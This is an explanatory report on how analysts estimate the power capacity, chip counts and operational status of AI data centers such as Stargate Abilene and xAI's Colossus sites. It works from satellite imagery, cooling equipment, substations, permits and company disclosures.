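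Comparing buildings on the same campus avoids many of these problems, because they have the same weather and probably the same rules for spare equipment. At Abilene, Epoch AI noticed that some buildings had the same design as earlier ones but slightly larger chillers. It inferred that the newer buildings had the same number of servers, each using slightly more power, which fitted the arrival of a newer Nvidia chip, the B300. This inference requires only that the larger chillers remove more heat, even if the model's estimates of their exact capacity are wrong.

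### Misidentified equipment

The largest error that Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying the cooling equipment. Its team applied a cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The team later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The model was designed for fans that draw air through evaporating water, but these fans only blew air over coils.

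Floor area was a useful check here. At the hyperscale average of 1,600 watts per square meter, 1.5 GW would need nearly a square kilometer of floor. AI buildings can be much denser than average, but an analyst should still recheck an estimate like that. This check catches only very large errors. If the wrong model had given twice the true figure, the estimate could easily have seemed plausible for a dense AI building.

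Sharper images reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, because a dry cooler and an air-cooled chiller can look alike even in an excellent image. Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to identify the exact equipment. Permits can also help, as at Omaha, where the fact sheet lists the cooling towers.

### Buildings without visible fans

Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans to count, and their cooling systems are hard to analyze from above, so Epoch AI leaves them out of its cooling model. This omission is important because the largest site by IT power in Epoch AI's database, New Carlisle, belongs to Amazon.

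For these buildings, analysts must rely on other evidence, such as permits, company statements and electrical equipment. Because Amazon reuses designs, an analyst who learns one building's capacity from a permit or company statement can apply it to others that look the same, as long as Amazon hasn't changed the equipment inside. Floor area is also more useful when the analyst compares it with that of a known building of the same design instead of using a national average.

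Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as racks get denser, because the cooling equipment will eventually need more room and more outside air. That would make future Amazon buildings easier to measure, but not those already in use.

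## What do substations, turbines and generators add?

Analysts can use electrical equipment to make a second estimate of a data center's power capacity, largely separate from the one based on cooling. This is especially useful for buildings without visible fans, such as Amazon's. But substations, turbines, backup generators and batteries do different jobs, so adding up their ratings will usually overestimate the site's capacity.

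### What each rating means

| Equipment | What its rating gives | Why the site's load can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Substation | The most power the site can take from the grid | Spare transformers, room for later buildings, or a utility that has agreed to supply less |
| Gas turbines | The most power the site can generate | Spare turbines, or turbines that run only when the grid fails |
| Backup generators | The load the owner wants to keep running in an outage | The owner may protect only part of the site |
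| Batteries | How fast they can release stored energy | They generate nothing and need charging |

Counting a substation's transformers can overstate its capacity because owners buy spares, as they do with chillers. At Stargate Abilene, the contractor Mortenson built a 1 GW substation with five main transformers. According to Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development*, the design includes a spare that stays in service, ready to take over. If the spare is one of the five, the other four must be able to carry 250 MW each, and an analyst who counted all five at that rating would get 1.25 GW.

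Owners also build substations ahead of demand. Mortenson started building the older, 200 MW substation at Abilene in May 2022, two years before anyone cleared land for the first data center buildings.

Backup generator capacity is often the closest indicator of a site's load. Epoch AI notes that companies often size generators to carry a site's peak load, so 50 generators of 3 MW each would suggest a peak of about 150 MW. This rule is becoming less reliable because the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup than their peak load. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* points out that training a model doesn't need the same guaranteed uptime as answering users, which is likely one reason they have less. Gas turbines can also take over during an outage.

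Batteries store electricity from the grid or from turbines, so they don't belong in a site's total supply, though they can cover a short outage or a brief peak. Their power is hard to judge from a count. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of two sites built by Elon Musk's company xAI, equates 119 of Tesla's container-sized Megapack batteries with about 120 MW. For an earlier date, it equates 168 Megapacks with 324 MW, nearly twice as much per unit. Similar containers can release their energy over different lengths of time, which may explain the gap. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports 720 Megapacks in a July 2026 image. At Cleanview's two ratios, their combined power would be between about 730 MW and 1,390 MW.

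### Recognizing the equipment from above

Gas turbines have more distinctive shapes than backup generators. At Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis data center, the Federation of American Scientists report identifies them by their round exhaust stacks, square gray filters over the air intakes, and white-blue parts shaped like mushroom caps. The turbines stand in rows, all facing the same way. Batteries and backup generators both look like pale boxes, so an analyst may need permit records or a photograph from the side to tell them apart.

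A satellite image doesn't show a substation's rating, but in the United States an analyst can at least look for the transformers and compare the yard's size with that of a substation whose capacity the utility has published.

Estimating capacity from substations is much harder in China and the Gulf, where many are indoors and an analyst can't count the transformers. A plain building could contain transformers moved indoors to reduce noise, equipment that only distributes power at medium voltage, or gas-insulated switchgear, which seals the high-voltage parts in metal enclosures filled with insulating gas. Gas-insulated equipment takes up much less ground than open-air equipment, so an analyst who compares the building with an American substation yard could seriously underestimate its capacity. Overhead lines may still show that the building receives high-voltage power, but not how much.

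### Documents that supply the ratings

American data centers normally need air-quality permits because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. The permit documents usually give the number and capacity of the generators. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* lists five gas turbines at Abilene, each rated at 34.1 MW, and gives their model number, their fuel and the site's coordinates. The applicant is the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association and the site is called Longhorn Data Center, so a search for "OpenAI" or "Stargate" would miss the document. The coordinates match those in another of the commission's summaries, for the developer Crusoe's application to add more generation.

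A first permit may cover only part of a project. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* reports that at least 38 Texas data centers have obtained minor air permits since 2024, covering more than 2,100 backup diesel generators, an average of about 55 per data center. More than half of these data centers estimated annual nitrogen oxide emissions just under the level that would have required public input and closer review. Several later applied for very large expansions.

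Utility statements are better evidence of grid supply, because the utility knows what it has agreed to deliver. The Memphis utility, MLGW, requires an engineering study for any new load of 5 MW or more and has published detailed figures for xAI (MLGW, 2025).

Grid connection requests are much weaker evidence. S&P Global reported that the Texas grid operator might have to connect as much as 188 GW of new large loads by 2030, more than twice its record peak of 85.5 GW. Developers are unlikely to build all of that. Requests for a single site can also vary widely. In May 2025, the options under discussion for xAI's second Memphis site ranged from 260 MW to 1.1 GW. A year later, according to Cleanview, the site still had no utility power.

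Other local records can fill gaps. Epoch AI recommends tax abatement agreements, in which a local government lowers a developer's taxes in return for investment, and cites one for Crusoe's Goodnight data center. State building filings include expected completion dates, which Epoch AI used to help work out when Abilene's second building opened.

### Colossus 1: substations and turbines in Memphis

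xAI built Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory beside an existing substation. An image from October 2025 shows three substations. MLGW had marked two of them on a Google Earth image in July 2024, giving 8 MW for the old one to the northeast and 150 MW for a planned one to the northwest. The third, to the southeast, is about as large as the northwest one, so the Federation of American Scientists report inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

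Figures from the utility, MLGW, agree. In May 2025, MLGW was supplying 8 MW through the old substation and 142 MW through the first new one. xAI had asked for another 150 MW, and a second new substation was under construction to provide it. MLGW had published these figures five months before the October image, so this was not a blind test of the method.

MLGW's figures also describe the power it agreed to supply, which may be less than the transformers can carry. According to an earlier MLGW document, *xAi Project Quick Facts*, the utility planned to raise the old substation to 50 MW, and xAI wanted another 100 MW. The split later became 8 MW and 142 MW, but the total was still the 150 MW xAI had requested. The 142 MW figure therefore looks like the contracted total minus 8 MW rather than a substation's rating.

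Even the contracted power is not always available. Louisville Public Media's *TVA approves power agreement for Elon Musk's supercomputer* (2024) reported that xAI had promised to install batteries and be able to cut its load on 30 minutes' notice. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies MLGW, wanted this protection for times of high demand.

A substation also supplies no power until it is connected. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the third substation looked complete in September 2025 but did not appear to be connected to the building. An image from February 2026 showed the cables in place.

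Before the new substations were ready, gas turbines supplied most of the power. In February 2025, xAI had about 200,000 chips at the site. Epoch AI estimates that these would need 278 MW of IT power, but the old substation could supply at most 50 MW. An analyst who looked only at grid equipment would have missed most of the data center's capacity. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) confirms that temporary turbines powered the first phase until the grid connection.

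xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit to run 15 turbines. On April 9, photographs taken from an airplane showed 35, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by a group that has challenged xAI's turbines in court. The mayor of Memphis claimed that only 15 of them were running, but thermal images two weeks later showed more than 30 in operation.

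The Federation of American Scientists report describes the 15 turbines as already permitted in 2024, which appears to be wrong. Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, reported that none of the turbines had a permit until July 2025, when the county approved 15. A satellite image from the day before the approval showed at least 24 turbines still on site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025).

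The application could have raised suspicion even without the photographs. Fifteen turbines of 16.5 MW each can generate about 248 MW. With 50 MW from the old substation, the total is just under 300 MW, but at a peak PUE of 1.4 the facility would have needed about 390 MW to run all its chips at full power.

xAI later removed most of the turbines. Cleanview counted 12 in an image from May 2026 and calculated the site's supply as follows:

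12 turbines × 16.5 MW = 198 MW

198 MW + 300 MW from the grid = 498 MW

Cleanview inferred the second 150 MW of grid power from the finished substation, and rightly left the batteries out of the sum.

Whether to count the turbines depends on how xAI uses them. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, described the 15 permitted turbines as "secondary emergency backup", which would leave 300 MW of grid power for normal use. But Epoch AI estimates that the site has 340 MW of IT power, or about 476 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4, so xAI couldn't run every chip at full power for long without the turbines. At 60–80% of capacity, Epoch AI's usual range for average consumption, the site would draw 286 to 381 MW, and the grid could supply most or all of that.

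### Stargate Abilene: combining the evidence

Epoch AI had six estimates of the facility power of each building at Abilene, some from direct reports of power capacity and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent.

Several public figures can serve as a rough check when divided among the buildings:

| Evidence | Published figure | Per building |
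|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's plan for the campus | 1.2 GW for eight buildings | 150 MW |
| Mortenson's two substations | 200 MW + 1 GW for eight buildings | 150 MW |
| Crusoe's first phase | More than 200 MW for two buildings | More than 100 MW |
| Oracle's September 2026 update | 618 MW for six buildings | 103 MW |

The lower figures evidently refer to IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 103 MW of IT power corresponds to 144 MW of facility power, close to Epoch AI's estimate. Crusoe (2025) gave both the 200 MW and the 1.2 GW in one announcement without distinguishing IT power from facility power. An analyst who took both as the same kind of power would conclude that the first two buildings needed about 100 MW each and the other six 167 MW each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) warns that reported capacities for Stargate sites are generally inconsistent in this way.

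Confusing IT power with total facility power can also make a substation look more adequate than it is. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes the 200 MW substation as enough for the first two buildings. That nearly matches the buildings' 206 MW of IT power, but at 147 MW each they would need 294 MW in total. The construction magazine ENR reported that the project added a gas plant because the substation would not be enough. The shortfall may have been brief or never have occurred, because Epoch AI estimates that the second building became fully operational on December 24, 2025, five days after Mortenson energized the first transformer in the larger substation.

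The gas plant has ten turbines. Five are the 34.1 MW units in the Texas notice, which total 170.5 MW. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* gives 360.5 MW for the whole plant, so the other five must average 38 MW each. Adding the plant's capacity to the 1.2 GW from the substations would give 195 MW per building, more than the highest of Epoch AI's six estimates.

That sum is probably wrong, because the turbines now seem to be mainly for backup. The permit application gave their purpose as "primary and backup power", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus*. Crusoe later told Floodlight that it would use them only for backup, although their permits allow continuous use. Floodlight's thermal images from late March 2026, about two weeks after Mortenson had fully energized the larger substation, showed one of the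 ten running. The images are consistent with Crusoe's account but show only a moment.

If the turbines are for backup, they also help explain why there are so few diesel generators. The early permits covered 62 generators. Even if all of them served the first two buildings and produced 3 MW each, they would supply only 186 MW of the 294 MW those buildings could need.

Crusoe has since applied to install 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. Global Energy Monitor puts the planned addition at 1,398 MW, which would bring on-site generation to nearly 1.8 GW, well above the facility power of the eight buildings. Some of the new capacity may be for expansion. OpenAI once planned to enlarge the campus to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on an adjacent 900 MW site. Attributing all the new turbines to the existing buildings could therefore overstate how much power those buildings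 use.

An energized substation doesn't show that the buildings it serves are in use, either. The larger substation was fully energized by March 10, 2026, and Epoch AI counted four buildings as operational from April 1. But on April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which implied that only two buildings were in use. Epoch AI then moved its date for the other two to late May, according to its *Changelog*.

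The six estimates behind the 147 MW figure are probably not all independent. Crusoe supplied both the campus's total power and the figure of up to 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips per building. If Crusoe exaggerated the chip count, a power estimate based on it would be too high, though it could still reveal a mismatch between the promised chips and the announced megawatts. The substation ratings come from a different company, and satellite images confirm that the substations exist. But the campus's planners presumably ordered them to match the 1.2 GW plan, so their combined rating is weak evidence of how much power the buildings need.

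The chillers provide the most independent evidence, because Epoch AI can count them without relying on any company's power figures. This evidence is still not fully independent, since Epoch AI tuned its cooling model using data from sites where it had other estimates.

Oracle reported its 618 MW figure later, and because it owns the chips, it has good reason to check what Crusoe delivers. But 618 MW is exactly six times the 103 MW per building that Crusoe had reported earlier, so Oracle may have been repeating a design figure instead of reporting a measurement.

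## How is power converted into a number of AI chips?

Analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by servers and networking equipment. They then multiply the number of chips by the speed of each one to get the site's computing capacity. For both steps, they have to know or guess which chips are inside.

### The formulas

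Epoch AI uses three formulas:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Performance = chip quantity × operations per second per chip

H100e = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Chip power is the thermal design power on the manufacturer's data sheet, roughly the most power the chip can draw continuously. Server overhead is the total power of an AI server divided by the power of its AI chips. It accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside the server. IT overhead is the IT power of the whole site divided by the power of its AI servers, so it covers equipment outside those servers, such as network switches. Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14 for every type of chip, based on expert advice and the reference design for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack.

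For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI calculates the server overhead from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses the GB200 NVL72's combined factor of 1.74 for both overheads. The right factor could be quite different, because it varies even among Nvidia's products, from about 1.6 for the B300 to 2.1 for the H100. If Google's or Amazon's servers had the same overheads as an H100 server, a factor of 1.74 would overestimate the number of chips by about 20%.

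The number in the last formula is the H100's peak speed in 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that, 3,958 trillion, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Epoch AI halves it because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs don't use sparsity. The analyst has to treat every other chip the same way, because comparing a newer chip's full listed speed with the H100's halved speed would double the result.

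### A worked example at 100 MW

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power. It could hold either of these:

| | GB200 NVL72 racks | H100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip power | 1,200 W | 700 W |
| Server overhead | 1.53 | 1.82 |
| IT overhead | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| IT power per chip | 2,088 W | 1,454 W |
| Chips in 100 MW | 47,900 | 68,800 |
| 8-bit operations per second per chip | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.979 × 10¹⁵ |
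| Computing capacity | 121,000 H100e | 68,800 H100e |

The GB200's power and speed come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*. The speed matches Nvidia's specifications, which list 720 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for a rack of 72 chips. That is 10 × 10¹⁵ per chip, or 5 × 10¹⁵ without sparsity. A server with eight H100s uses at most 10.2 kW, according to Nvidia. That is 1,275 W per chip, or 1.82 times the chip's own 700 W.

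The site would have 76% more computing capacity with GB200s than with H100s, even though it would have 30% fewer chips. An analyst who mistakes one for the other will get the capacity wrong by a factor of 1.76. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so a mistake about the chips can easily cause a larger error than the power estimate does.

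Nvidia gives a maximum power of 227 kW for a rack of its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which holds 72 chips. With the same IT overhead, 100 MW would power only about 27,800 of these chips.

### Checking the power per chip

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, provides a good check on the H100 figure because it has disclosed both its power capacity and its number of chips. In 2024, it added 197,000 chips and 290 MW, or 1,472 W per chip. The formula gives 1,454 W, about 1% less. For this comparison, Epoch AI assumed that nearly all the new chips were H100s or the similar H200s, and that CoreWeave was reporting IT power. The second assumption looks safe. If the 290 MW were facility power, even a peak PUE of 1.2 would leave only 1,227 W of IT power per chip, less than the servers alone can draw.

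Abilene is a weaker check on the GB200 figure. Epoch AI's record lists 254,674 H100e for the first two buildings, which works out to 100,800 chips, or exactly 1,400 full racks. Dividing the buildings' 206 MW of IT power by the chip count gives 2,044 W per chip, about 2% below the formula. But the power and chip figures both seem to come from Crusoe's plans, so the agreement is little evidence of what is running in the buildings.

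Other published power figures for the GB200 are lower than Epoch AI's. Nvidia puts a rack at about 120 kW, whereas Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 implies about 132 kW. Using Nvidia's figure, 100 MW would power about 52,600 chips, 10% more than in the table. SemiAnalysis uses 1.87 kW per chip, which is less than Epoch AI's 2.09 kW even though it includes a share of the cooling. SemiAnalysis uses this figure to calculate the energy needed to generate text, so it may be closer to typical consumption than the maximum.

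Companies can also install more chips than the formula gives. Nvidia offers software that moves unused power between groups of racks, and advertises that it allows up to 40% more chips within the same site power. That figure is the vendor's best case and depends on a suitable cooling design, and the chips couldn't all run at full power at once. Still, dividing a site's power by the chips' rated power no longer gives a firm upper limit on the number of chips.

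### Confusing units

A published chip count can be ambiguous by a factor of two because sources differ on what they count as a chip. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, and each B200 contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million chips of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Epoch AI concluded that he was counting dies and that the company had shipped 3 million chips.

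Power figures can help show whether a reported chip count refers to single chips or superchips. Crusoe's plan for up to 50,000 GB200 chips per building at Abilene would require about 104 MW of IT power if these were single chips, and 209 MW if they were superchips. Crusoe's own figure of 103 MW per building fits single chips.

Confusing IT power with facility power can be just as misleading. To check its estimate of CoreWeave's computing capacity, Epoch AI divided Abilene's 510,000 H100e by 590 MW, which it described as IT power, and got 864 H100e per megawatt. But 590 MW is almost exactly the facility power of four buildings at Abilene. Their IT power would be about 412 MW, which gives roughly 1,240 H100e per megawatt.

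Epoch AI applied the lower ratio to CoreWeave's 850 MW and got 734,000 H100e, close to its main estimate of 781,000. The higher ratio would have given about 1.05 million, so the close match resulted from the confusion over power. Abilene was a poor comparison because at least half of CoreWeave's chips were H100s and H200s, which provide much less computing per megawatt than Abilene's GB200s. The main estimate is therefore probably still sound.

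### Inferring the type of chip

Companies occasionally reveal which chips a site holds, as Crusoe did at Abilene. In most cases, Epoch AI infers the chip type from who owns the chips and when the site opened, using estimates of which companies bought which chips in each quarter.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips Nvidia has sold from its revenue. Nvidia publishes its data center revenue every quarter and often comments on how much came from each generation of chips. Epoch AI divides the revenue from each type of chip by an estimated average price, such as $33,000 to $42,000 for each chip in a GB200 system.

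The next step is to divide those chips among their buyers. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much each one buys. Epoch AI estimated shares of about 21% for Microsoft, 13% for Meta, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle in 2025. It checked the figures for Microsoft and Meta against their total capital spending. It also assumed that the large American buyers bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China.

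Finally, Epoch AI applies its usual one-quarter lag between sale and use. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center operational by the second quarter of 2025 holds B200s. For a Google data center operational in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of TPUs, which are Google-designed AI chips.

The lag matters most when one generation is replacing another. Blackwell chips brought in about a third of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter ending January 2025, and nearly 70% of its data center computing revenue in the next quarter. For a site that opened around then, an error of one quarter in the lag could greatly change the estimated mix of chips. Nvidia was still selling many older chips in the second of those quarters, so the assumption that a Microsoft site held only B200s was an educated guess.

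The lag can also change. Epoch AI's model of CoreWeave assumes a lag of one quarter for early 2025 but about five weeks for the end of the year. By then, CoreWeave was installing chips faster, and buying them a quarter early would have left billions of dollars' worth of equipment in storage.

A company's purchases also don't show which chips went to which building. By August 2024, Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s, according to a media report cited by Epoch AI. If Nvidia delivered all of them, they would equal about 1 million H100e and need more than 800 MW of IT power. Buyers canceled or delayed some of their early orders, but Epoch AI thinks Google still bought many Nvidia chips in 2025. Some of Google's data centers therefore probably hold Nvidia chips alongside TPUs or instead of them.

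### How much the sales estimates matter

The sales estimates are themselves uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of them a 90% interval that extends a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It rates its Nvidia figures as the most certain and its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips as the least.

An error in total chip sales has little effect on the estimate for a single site, because the estimate depends only on the proportions of different chips. Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million Blackwell chips shipped outside China by October 2025, about 15% below Huang's corrected figure of 3 million. For the previous generation, it gave 4.3 million, against Huang's 4 million. If all the Blackwell chips were GB200s and the rest were H100s, the model's totals would imply an average of 927 H100e per megawatt of IT power and Huang's would imply 959, a difference of only 3%. The error is much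 larger when a site's chips are unlike the average.

For some companies, the chip estimates depend partly on the data center estimates. Epoch AI estimates xAI's chip holdings from its analysis of the two Colossus sites, and uses its analysis of Amazon's data centers to help estimate Amazon's holdings. Using those holdings to infer which chips are in the same buildings would be circular, so Epoch AI says it relies only on ownership data that is independent of its data center analysis. For Amazon, that leaves mainly a company disclosure about one generation of Trainium and fairly limited analyst coverage. Amazon's buildings also have no visible fans to count, so both their power and their chips are harder to estimate than usual.

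### How the errors combine

The formulas multiply and divide, so errors combine as factors. Suppose an analyst estimates that a site has 100 MW of IT power, with an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4, but can't tell whether it holds H100s, GB200s or a mixture. The site could have anywhere from 688 to 1,210 H100e per megawatt. The geometric mean of those figures is about 910, within a factor of 1.33 of both, so the central estimate is 91,000 H100e.

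If both errors are as large as these factors and point in the same direction, the result will be off by 1.4 × 1.33 = 1.86. This gives a range of 49,000 to 169,000 H100e. Independent errors will often partly cancel out, so that range is too wide for most purposes. Treating 1.33 as an 80% range too, the usual approximation is:

Combined factor = exp(√((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.33)²)) ≈ 1.55

The 80% range is then about 59,000 to 141,000 H100e, a factor of 1.55 either side of the central estimate. Learning the exact type of chip would reduce that factor to 1.4, and learning the exact power would reduce it to 1.33, so either would narrow the range by a similar amount. Adding a 10% uncertainty about the overheads would raise the factor only from 1.55 to 1.57.

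If the analyst knows that the whole site uses one type of chip, but not which, two estimates are more informative than one. The site has about 69,000 H100e (range 49,000 to 96,000) if it holds H100s, or about 121,000 (range 86,000 to 169,000) if it holds GB200s. The ranges barely overlap, so a reliable report of the chip type would rule out most of the other chip's range.

Company disclosures can narrow the range much further. For CoreWeave, which publishes its power capacity, Epoch AI's 90% interval at the end of 2025 was 758,000 to 805,000 H100e, about 3% either side of the central estimate. This interval is probably too narrow. The simulation accounts for uncertainty about Nvidia's sales, the lag and the power of newer chips, but not about whether the disclosed megawatts were IT power or whether installed chips used all of that capacity.

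### What H100-equivalents leave out

H100-equivalents measure only how fast chips can do arithmetic. When an AI model generates text, the chips must also read the model from memory repeatedly, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China, counts as only about 0.15 H100e. But it has very fast memory, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than an H100 at serving users. An estimate in H100e could therefore greatly understate how useful a site full of H20s is for that work.

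Memory distorts the comparison between the H100 and GB200 less, because the GB200's memory is 2.4 times as fast and its arithmetic 2.5 times as fast. The larger difference is in networking, because an H100 server has eight chips, whereas a GB200 rack links 72 so closely that they can work almost like one large chip. Nvidia projects that GB200s can train a model with 1.8 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) four times as fast as almost the same number of H100s, and run very large models 30 times as fast. Nvidia chose cases that suit its new product, but its projections suggest that counting a GB200 as 2.5 H100e understates its advantage on the largest models.

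The choice of 8-bit arithmetic also affects the estimate. SemiAnalysis lists the GB200 as twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit, and Epoch AI considers 4-bit the more likely choice for serving users. The H100's data sheet lists no 4-bit speed.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) used this index and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting only H100e would have missed much of that growth.

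Software can also make a large difference. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that a model developed on one kind of chip may not run well on another without changes. The point applies to any chip with less mature software, though Google has a reason to discourage buyers from comparing advertised speeds, since it sells access to its own chips as well as Nvidia's.

H100-equivalents also don't depend on how busy the chips are or what they are used for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents separate estimates of how much computing five leading AI developers use for research, training and answering users. These estimates cover each company as a whole, so they don't show how the chips in any one building are used.

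Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. Even a nearly perfect estimate of the chips at an Oracle site therefore wouldn't show how many of them OpenAI was using.

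## How can an analyst tell whether a site is running?

A data center can look finished from the outside but stand idle for months while workers fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Satellite images show almost none of this work. Large sites also open in stages, so half a building may be running while crews install chillers for the other half. Companies also define "operational" differently. Epoch AI notes that some count from the day a site draws power and others from the day its chips come online.

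Sources give at least three start dates for the first two buildings at Stargate Abilene. SynMax reports that the data provider Industrial Information Resources (IIR) dates both to July 31, 2025, and that Crusoe gives September 30. Epoch AI considers the second building fully operational only from December 24. All three dates could be right if they mark different stages.

### From finished roof to parked cars

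A completed roof and installed cooling are the weakest signs, because they show only that a building could soon run. Missing cooling is much more informative. In late October 2025, Knuhtsen and colleagues saw several buildings without chillers at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, and concluded that the company would miss its target of delivering 250 MW by the end of the year.

The departure of cranes and other construction equipment is somewhat better evidence. At Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI dated the start of Building 2 to November 2024, when workers had just finished its cooling towers, but recorded that it was confident only in April 2025, after a March image showed no obvious construction. Equipment elsewhere on a site doesn't rule out operation, though. At Colossus 1, the Federation of American Scientists report found what looked like a construction storage lot beside a data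 center that was already running.

Parked cars show that people are on site, but those people may be construction workers. The report therefore treats vehicles as weak evidence by themselves. Comparing the number of cars beside different buildings can be more useful. In March 2026, Epoch AI noticed fewer cars beside Abilene's Buildings 3 and 4 than beside the first two, and suggested that Buildings 3 and 4 were still ramping up. Epoch AI later corrected their start date from April 1 to late May, which suggests that the cars were a better guide than the buildings' finished appearance.

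### Water vapor

A cooling tower blows out warm, damp air. If the outside air is cold enough, some of the moisture condenses into droplets and forms a white plume. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* describes visible steam as clear evidence that two buildings at the site were operating. A plume shows that a tower is removing heat, but the tower may only be running for a test.

A site can be running without a visible plume. On a warm, dry day, the air can absorb all the moisture from a cooling tower without any droplets forming, even when the tower is under heavy load. Air-cooled chillers don't evaporate water, so they produce no plume in any weather. Comparing towers in the same image removes most of the weather's effect. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, for example, a March 2026 image showed vapor over one building but none over another, which still had a crane above it.

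### Why turning fans leave colored ghosts

Many satellites record the colors in an image at slightly different moments. Keto and Watters (2024), in *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images*, explain how this works on Planet's SuperDove satellites. Eight strips of colored filter lie side by side across the camera's sensor, and the satellite's motion carries each strip over the same ground in turn. The delay between neighboring strips is:

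Delay = width of one strip on the ground ÷ satellite's speed over the ground

2.8 km ÷ 7.0 km per second = 0.4 seconds

Software then overlays the colors. Objects that stayed still line up, but a moving object appears in a different place in each color. An airplane on a San Diego runway, for example, appeared as three airplanes, one red, one green and one blue. *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery* (2024) gives a delay of about 0.8 seconds between the blue and green bands, which is consistent with those filters being two strips apart.

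A satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan stays in one place but its blades appear at a different angle in each color. SuperDove's pixels are several meters wide, too coarse to show this ghosting, so analysts look for it in images with pixels of about 30 cm. The delay varies between satellites. QuickBird, an older high-resolution satellite, took its black-and-white and color images 0.2 seconds apart.

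Ghosts show that a fan is turning, but not how fast. Suppose a fan has five blades, 72° apart. At 1.8 turns per second, it turns about 130° in 0.2 seconds, so the blades land between their earlier positions and the colors separate. At exactly two turns per second, it turns 144° in that time, so each blade lands where another one was and there is no ghost. A fan without a ghost may therefore still be turning, and an analyst can't use ghosts to estimate how hard the cooling system is working.

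Stationary objects can also look displaced if they are high above the ground, because the satellite records each color from a slightly different position. The effect is tiny for a data center. A satellite at an altitude of 500 km moves about 1.5 km in 0.2 seconds, which would shift a roof 20 meters high by about 6 cm, a fifth of a pixel. The effect would also shift everything on the roof equally, so colored fans on an otherwise sharp roof are almost certainly moving.

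The number of moving fans also matters. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes ghosts on many fans, together with cars at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings were operational. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* records ghosts on only a few fans at another Meta site, where construction equipment was still present, and keeps the capacity at zero. That seems right, because companies test fans before the computers start, and wind can turn an idle fan.

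### What heat shows

Thermal cameras detect the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal satellite images, released an image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The image's resolution is 3.5 meters, so a chiller 12 meters long and 2.5 meters wide would be about three pixels long and less than one pixel wide. At that resolution, an analyst can distinguish rows of cooling units but not individual fans.

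SatVu claims that the image shows distinct heat from chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and makes clear which parts of the mine were active. The company gave no temperatures or estimate of the load, and didn't compare the image with the mine's electricity records. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the image most likely dates from 2023, because SatVu's HotSat-1 satellite failed that December. SatVu nevertheless described the activity as "near-real-time".

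Thermal cameras work at night, but clouds block the infrared light they need, even though SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promises monitoring around the clock "regardless of weather". SatVu launched a replacement satellite, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026, so it can take new images. The Federation of American Scientists report still lists thermal images of data centers as a subject for future research.

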